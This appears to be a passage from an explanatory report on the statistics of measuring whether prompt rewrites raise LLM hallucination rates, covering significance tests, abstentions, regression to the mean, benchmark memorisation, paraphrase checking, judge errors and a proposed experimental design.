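Even when the same questions are answered with and without a rewrite, chance, abstentions, the choice of questions and how answers are marked can each make two equally good prompts score differently, or hide a real difference.

### Differences due to chance

Suppose a developer tests a fixed rewrite on 1,000 questions. It breaks 60 answers and repairs 40, so wrong answers rise by 20, or 2 points. The other 900 questions don't help to decide which prompt is better, because both prompts did equally well on them. If the rewrite made no difference overall, each of the 100 changed answers would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. *McNemar's test* compares the imbalance with what coin tosses would produce:

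z = (broken − repaired) / √(broken + repaired) = (60 − 40) / √100 = 2.0

Chance alone would produce an imbalance this large about 4.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.046), just under the usual 5% threshold. A more cautious version, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses to compare models, subtracts 1 from the imbalance and squares the result:

χ² = (|60 − 40| − 1)² / (60 + 40) = 3.61

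This gives p ≈ 0.057, so the same data pass one version of the test and fail the other.

The result looks even weaker if the developer has tested five rewrites. Even if none had an effect, the chance that at least one would pass the 5% threshold could be as high as 23%. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.01 here. The p-value of 0.046 is well above that. If the rewrite really breaks 6% of answers and repairs 4%, the developer would need about 2,900 questions to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected threshold.

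Pairing the answers already helps a lot. If the developer had instead tested the original wording on 1,000 questions and the rewrites on a different 1,000, with accuracies of 70% and 68%, z would have been only about 1.0.

Repeating each question also makes comparisons more reliable. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates *data noise*, which comes from the particular questions in a test, from *prediction noise*, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. HumanEval, a programming test, has only 164 problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Either pairing the answers or averaging over repeated answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than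 data noise in paired comparisons, so asking each question several times can be worthwhile.

Picking out the best or worst of several prompts adds another error. If five rewrites had no real effect and each measured difference had a standard error of one point, the worst of them would still appear to lower the score by about a point. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the corresponding error for the best of several rewritten prompts. The winner's apparent advantage on a small test set shrank on separate questions by about as much as would be expected from noise. In the QueryBandits experiment, the loss from the "expand" instruction was several times larger than chance would explain, so this error does not seriously call that result into question. It matters more for the small differences among the other rewrites.

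### Abstentions that turn into answers

In another invented example, a developer gives a model 1,000 questions with each of two prompts.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 700 | 200 | 100 |
| Prompt B | 740 | 260 | 0 |

With prompt B, accuracy rises by 4 percentage points and false answers rise by 6. If all the other answers stayed the same, the model guessed at the 100 questions it used to decline and got 40 of them right. Whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty for a false answer. If a right answer earns one point and a false one loses c points, prompt B changes the score by 40 − 60c, so it is better only if c is below two-thirds. That condition holds in a pub quiz, where c is zero, but c is probably far above one in a pharmacy.

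Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme real case in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They told seven models to write several paraphrases of a question, use them with the original to work out what the user meant, and then answer. The questions came from SimpleQA, the test of short facts. The table shows results for five of the models, without and then with the paraphrasing instruction.

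| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 56.7% → 40.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |

Faghih and colleagues conclude that the method improved performance for six of the seven models, because those six models gave more right answers. They also gave more false answers, though the increase was negligible for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o, the one model not counted as improved, was the only one that gave fewer false answers.

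This is unusually direct evidence that a fixed instruction to rephrase can increase hallucination, because the questions ask for facts in free text and the study counts abstentions separately. The instruction also told the models to say when they didn't know, so a ban on abstaining doesn't explain the extra guesses. Writing out several versions of a question may make a model more likely to answer it, but the study didn't test this.

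In another test, GPT-3.5 answered a paraphrase of the question written by a different model. Its right answers fell from 9.1% to 7.1% and its wrong answers from 36.5% to 27.8%, because it abstained more. A developer who wanted GPT-3.5 to hallucinate less but looked only at accuracy would therefore have chosen the original question, which produced more wrong answers.

### Choosing questions by their earlier answers

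Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. A researcher keeps the 50 or so questions that the model gets right on the first attempt, rewrites them and asks again. About 25 of the new answers will be wrong even if the rewrite has no effect. If the researcher had kept the questions the model got wrong instead, the same rewrite would have appeared to fix about 25 answers. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, and it happens because an extreme first result is partly luck, which doesn't carry over to the second attempt.

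Stricter selection reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A question that a model answers correctly 90% of the time has a 53% chance of passing a test that requires six correct answers out of six. The model will still answer it incorrectly in one in ten further attempts, whatever the prompt.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two versions of the same model, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, ten times each, and looked for changes too large to be measurement error. Among the questions that Llama 3 got right at most 20% of the time, 163 improved and none got worse. Among those it got right at least 80% of the time, 105 got worse and none improved. Cacioli attributes this pattern to both regression toward the middle and real differences between the versions. Part of the pattern is unavoidable, since accuracy can't fall on a question that a model never gets right.

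Researchers can control for regression to the mean by choosing the questions first and then generating new answers to the unaltered versions, as Lin and colleagues did after sorting their maths problems into stable and unstable ones. The new baseline then contains the same regression as the results for the rewritten questions, so the regression cancels out when the two are compared.

Cacioli found a reliable change in 21% of all the questions, but in 62% after excluding those that both versions always got right or always got wrong. A rewriting trial that keeps only questions with unstable answers, as the QueryBandits experiment did, can also exaggerate the effect on ordinary questions, even with a fair baseline.

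A count of repaired and broken answers from a single run also includes many accidental changes and misses many real ones. When Cacioli compared one answer from each version, results appeared to have changed on 329 questions, but 83 of those showed no reliable change over ten attempts. The comparison also missed 179 of the 425 questions whose results had reliably changed. Three answers per question would have been enough for fairly reliable scores.

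### Familiar wording

Most trials use published test questions, which a model may have seen in training. If it has, the original wording has an advantage over any rewrite. Cho and colleagues gave this as the reason their algorithms tended to leave such questions unchanged.

Models usually score lower in tests that reword benchmark questions. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They tested 34 models, comparing each model's score on the original questions with its scores on random mixtures of original and reworded ones. On MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, 28 models did worse on the mixtures, five did about the same and one did better. The models' ranking hardly changed.

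If memorisation caused the loss of accuracy, the loss should be larger on older benchmarks, because their questions have had longer to spread across the web. Lunardi and colleagues found a tendency in that direction, but it wasn't statistically significant. With only six benchmarks, all published between 2017 and 2020, the comparison was unlikely to settle the question. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) also found that two models with 7 billion parameters were less accurate on reworded science questions. It suggests that the cause is memorisation or a more general dependence on wording.

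Faghih and colleagues argue that memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because models often fail on the original wording and succeed on a paraphrase. For example, GPT-4o answered most of the paraphrases correctly for 17% of the school maths problems it got wrong in their original wording. This is a good argument against treating every answer lost after rewording as a sign of memorisation. But familiar wording could still give a smaller advantage, because a model may have memorised only some of the questions, and rewording the others could still correct some answers and spoil others.

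The original wording can also help or hinder a model that has never seen the question. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded the answer options in an easy science test but left the questions unchanged. For a model with about a billion parameters, this corrected 102 wrong answers but made 149 correct answers wrong, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (McNemar's test, z ≈ 3.0). According to the study, the net effect depends on how closely the original phrasing resembles the model's training text. The model had chosen some correct options because their phrasing was familiar and rejected others because their phrasing was awkward.

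Benchmark trials probably overstate the harm from rewriting, but by an unknown amount. Customers' questions seldom appear word for word in the training data, so rewriting them loses less of the advantage of familiar wording.

### Checking that a rewrite asks the same thing

To study the effect of wording alone, researchers must remove any rewrite that changes the meaning, but they can't read hundreds of thousands of rewrites. Lunardi and colleagues inferred that their paraphrases were sound partly because average accuracy was 54% on both the first and last of the five paraphrases. That comparison would not reveal a fault equally common in both. They planned to check the paraphrases by hand later.

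Many automatic checks use *entailment*: one text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. In *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025) count a paraphrase as a hallucination if the source doesn't entail it. If the source is "The weather is cold and wet", a paraphrase that adds wind is a hallucination, but one that mentions only the cold isn't. This definition doesn't cover lost details, and a rewritten question that loses a condition can be just as harmful as one that gains a false detail. A check on rewriting therefore has to test entailment in both directions.

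People agree fairly well on such cases. Three annotators of the English paraphrases had an agreement score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A small entailment model also did reasonably well. Given a good paraphrase and a faulty one, it picked out the faulty one with an F1 score of 0.90. But choosing between two paraphrases is easier than judging one alone, and people had written most of the faulty ones to contain a definite error, such as a changed number or date.

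Faghih and colleagues used a stricter procedure, keeping a paraphrase only if a model judge accepted it, an entailment model found that each version entailed the other, and the wording had changed enough. People then checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic verdicts on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark.

Even this error rate is large compared with the effects under study. Agreement was lowest for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, at 92.4%. On that benchmark, all 13 models in the main comparison lost 3 to 6 points of accuracy when the researchers averaged over the different wordings. If most of the disputed pairs were paraphrases that had wrongly passed the check, they could explain the whole loss.

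The researchers then repeated the maths test using only the paraphrases that a second judge, GPT-5, also accepted. The table shows how often the model's most common result across the paraphrases differed from its result on the original.

| Model | One judge | Two judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.7% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | 13.7% | 13.1% |

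The overall pattern survived, as Faghih and colleagues stress, but for the three strongest models in the table, the apparent instability fell by between a quarter and a half under the second judge. Faulty paraphrases may therefore explain much of the remaining sensitivity of strong models, while weaker models do seem to depend on the wording.

A trial of a rewriting product, by contrast, needs to keep rewrites that change the query's meaning, because those changes are part of the harm. Discarding these rewrites would make the product look safer than it is.

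### Errors in marking

A model judge makes two kinds of mistake. Its *sensitivity* is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through the consequences:

judged accuracy = true accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

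Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If a model's true accuracy is 70% without a rewrite and 65% with one, the judged figures are 72% and 69%. The 5-point loss has shrunk to 3 points. With equal error rates for both prompts, any difference shrinks by the same factor:

sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6

Equal errors therefore make harm harder to detect but can't create it. Researchers can undo the shrinkage by having people mark a sample of the answers, estimating the judge's two rates from that sample, and solving the formula for true accuracy. This correction adds uncertainty because the rates are estimates.

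A judge's errors are more misleading when their rates differ between prompts. Suppose the judge accepts every right answer, but also accepts 10% of wrong answers when they are short and 20% when they are long. If one prompt produces short answers, another produces long ones, and both are right 70% of the time, their judged accuracies are 73% and 76%. The prompt with long answers appears 3 points better even though the two are equally accurate. If it were right only 67% of the time, its judged accuracy would be 73.6%, still slightly higher than the other prompt's.

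Only some judges give long answers such an advantage. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers, one of them padded. Three judges favoured the longer answer, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44. Claude slightly favoured the shorter one, at −0.12, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral, at −0.04. This is mildly reassuring about the QueryBandits experiment, which used GPT-4o as its judge, although there GPT-4o checked answers against a reference instead of choosing the better of two.

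Cho and colleagues also compared their judge's verdicts on 1,000 questions with those of other models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, and found agreement of about 90%. The disagreements could matter if they were more common for some rewrites than for others. All the judges came from OpenAI, so they may share some mistakes that comparing them can't reveal.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a case in which an LLM judge reversed the ranking of two small models. Their true accuracy on a set of maths questions differed by 0.3 points, but the judge's verdicts gave a difference of 4.6 points in the other direction. The judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other (sensitivity + specificity − 1 was about 0.52 and 0.40). Fiedler warns that correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates can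 make such a mistake worse. The same could happen when comparing two prompts for one model if the prompts change the style of its answers, so researchers need a sample of human-graded answers for each prompt.

Simple marking software can be just as unfair. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a program that took the last option mentioned in a response as the answer. If a model gave the right letter and then explained why the others were wrong, the program marked the last letter in the explanation. This penalised wordy answers so heavily that it created a false difference of 29.8 points between two versions of a model. Telling a model to "think step by step" makes its answers longer, so a program like this could make that instruction look very harmful.

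### Several wordings of one instruction

Researchers usually test a strategy such as "paraphrase" or "expand" with only one wording of the instruction, though many are possible. Early studies suggested that this choice could greatly affect results. Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that small formatting changes that didn't affect meaning could shift accuracy by up to 76 points. In a much bigger comparison in 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues found large differences in results between versions of the same instruction, and argued for testing models with several prompts.

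Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the variation in accuracy between prompts comes from the scoring. They tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions around each question. On a science test, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, ranged from 25% to 90% when the software compared the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation across the 12 versions was 28 points with this method, but about half a point when a language model graded the answers. On a set of maths problems, carefully written marking rules gave results about as stable as grading by a language model.

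Individual answers were less stable than the averages, though. People marked a sample of the answers to all 12 versions, and only 73% of the questions had the same result every time. On the hardest test, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 52%. The averages stayed level because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others.

Hua and colleagues also changed only the instructions and answer format, whereas Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions, turned off the randomness in the models' output and used four models as judges. GPT-4o's average accuracy on SimpleQA fell by only 2.4 points, but 34% of the questions received at least two different verdicts (right, wrong or abstained) across the wordings. The two studies are compatible because better scoring removes most of the large swings in average accuracy, even though many individual answers still change.

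Some wordings do change the average, particularly in small models. Gogoulou and colleagues tested six instructions for having models identify which of two paraphrases contained a hallucination. Llama-3-8B's F1 score ranged from 0.35 to 0.87. The best instruction reversed the task by asking which paraphrase the source supported, but the model's scores with the other five still ranged from 0.35 to 0.60. The 70-billion-parameter version varied less, from 0.69 to 0.94.

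*Brittlebench* (2026) measured how much small changes to prompts reorder a ranking of models. A correlation of 1 means that the order stays the same. With zero-shot prompts, the correlation was between 0.80 and 0.89 after rewording and 0.63 after changes to line breaks. Most changes affected the ranking less when the prompt included worked examples. For typing errors, the correlation was 0.82 without examples and 0.95 with them. This is one of the few results here on zero-shot prompting in the ordinary sense, but it concerns the stability of rankings, not the number of false answers.

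The precision of a comparison between prompting strategies depends as much on the number of wordings tested as on the number of questions. Suppose accuracy varies between wordings of the same instruction with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a trial compares one wording of "paraphrase" with one of "expand", the choice of wording alone gives the difference in accuracy a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Adding more questions wouldn't reduce this, but averaging over eight wordings of each instruction would bring it down to 1 point. Kotte's three versions of a rewriting instruction made between 24% and 42% of searches worse, which suggests that the variation can be larger than in this example.

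### One version of one model

The main QueryBandits results come from one answering model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An instruction can have opposite effects on two models from the same company, as the paraphrasing instruction did on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

A small update can also change many answers. Llama 3.1 scored only 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 on Cacioli's questions, but it did reliably better on 11.0% of them and reliably worse on 10.3%. It was better at economics, law and psychology and worse at physics. A rewrite that helped the older version with physics questions might affect the newer one differently. Companies can update a model without changing its name. Cacioli cites an earlier study in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

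Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, but the evidence is mixed. Faghih and colleagues found that larger models and models that reason before answering were generally more consistent. With reasoning on, Qwen3 8B's usual result across the paraphrases differed from its result on the original wording for 8% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with 16% with reasoning off. On SimpleQA, turning reasoning on raised the figure from 16% to 20%. Reasoning may help a model recognise a misconception however someone phrases it, but it can't supply an obscure fact the model never learned.

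### A test that would give a clear answer

A company that runs an assistant could avoid most of these problems with one experiment. It would randomly sample about 3,000 factual questions that its users had recently asked, keeping the users' wording. Before seeing any output, experts would write reference answers and mark the questions with no known answer, which a model should decline to answer. Nobody would drop a question because of how a model had answered it.

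The model would receive each question unaltered and with each strategy applied, such as three kinds of rewrite and two added instructions. Each strategy would have at least eight wordings, written in advance, with one chosen at random for each question. The model would answer every prompt three times, giving 54,000 answers across five strategies and the unaltered questions. Repeating the unaltered questions would show how much the answers vary by chance.

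A model judge could sort the answers into right, wrong and abstained. People would grade a few hundred answers from each strategy without knowing which prompt produced them, so that the company could correct the judge's errors separately for each strategy. The graders would also look for false statements in the explanations.

Without seeing the answers, other people would compare a sample of the rewrites with the original questions and note any lost condition, added detail or change of meaning. The faulty rewrites would stay in the totals, because real users would receive answers to them. The notes would show how often false answers followed faulty rewrites compared with sound ones.

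The company would choose the change in false answers per 100 questions as its main measure beforehand, and report the changes in right answers and abstentions beside it. It would treat the question as the unit of analysis, since three answers to the same question are not independent. With five strategies, the significance threshold for each would be 0.01. If false answers rose with most of a strategy's wordings, the strategy would probably be the cause. If they rose with only one or two, the company could look for a better wording.

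The questions and reference answers are the expensive parts, and the company could reuse them. When it changed to a new model, it could check that none of the facts were out of date, then repeat the whole comparison, paying only to generate new answers and have people mark a new sample.
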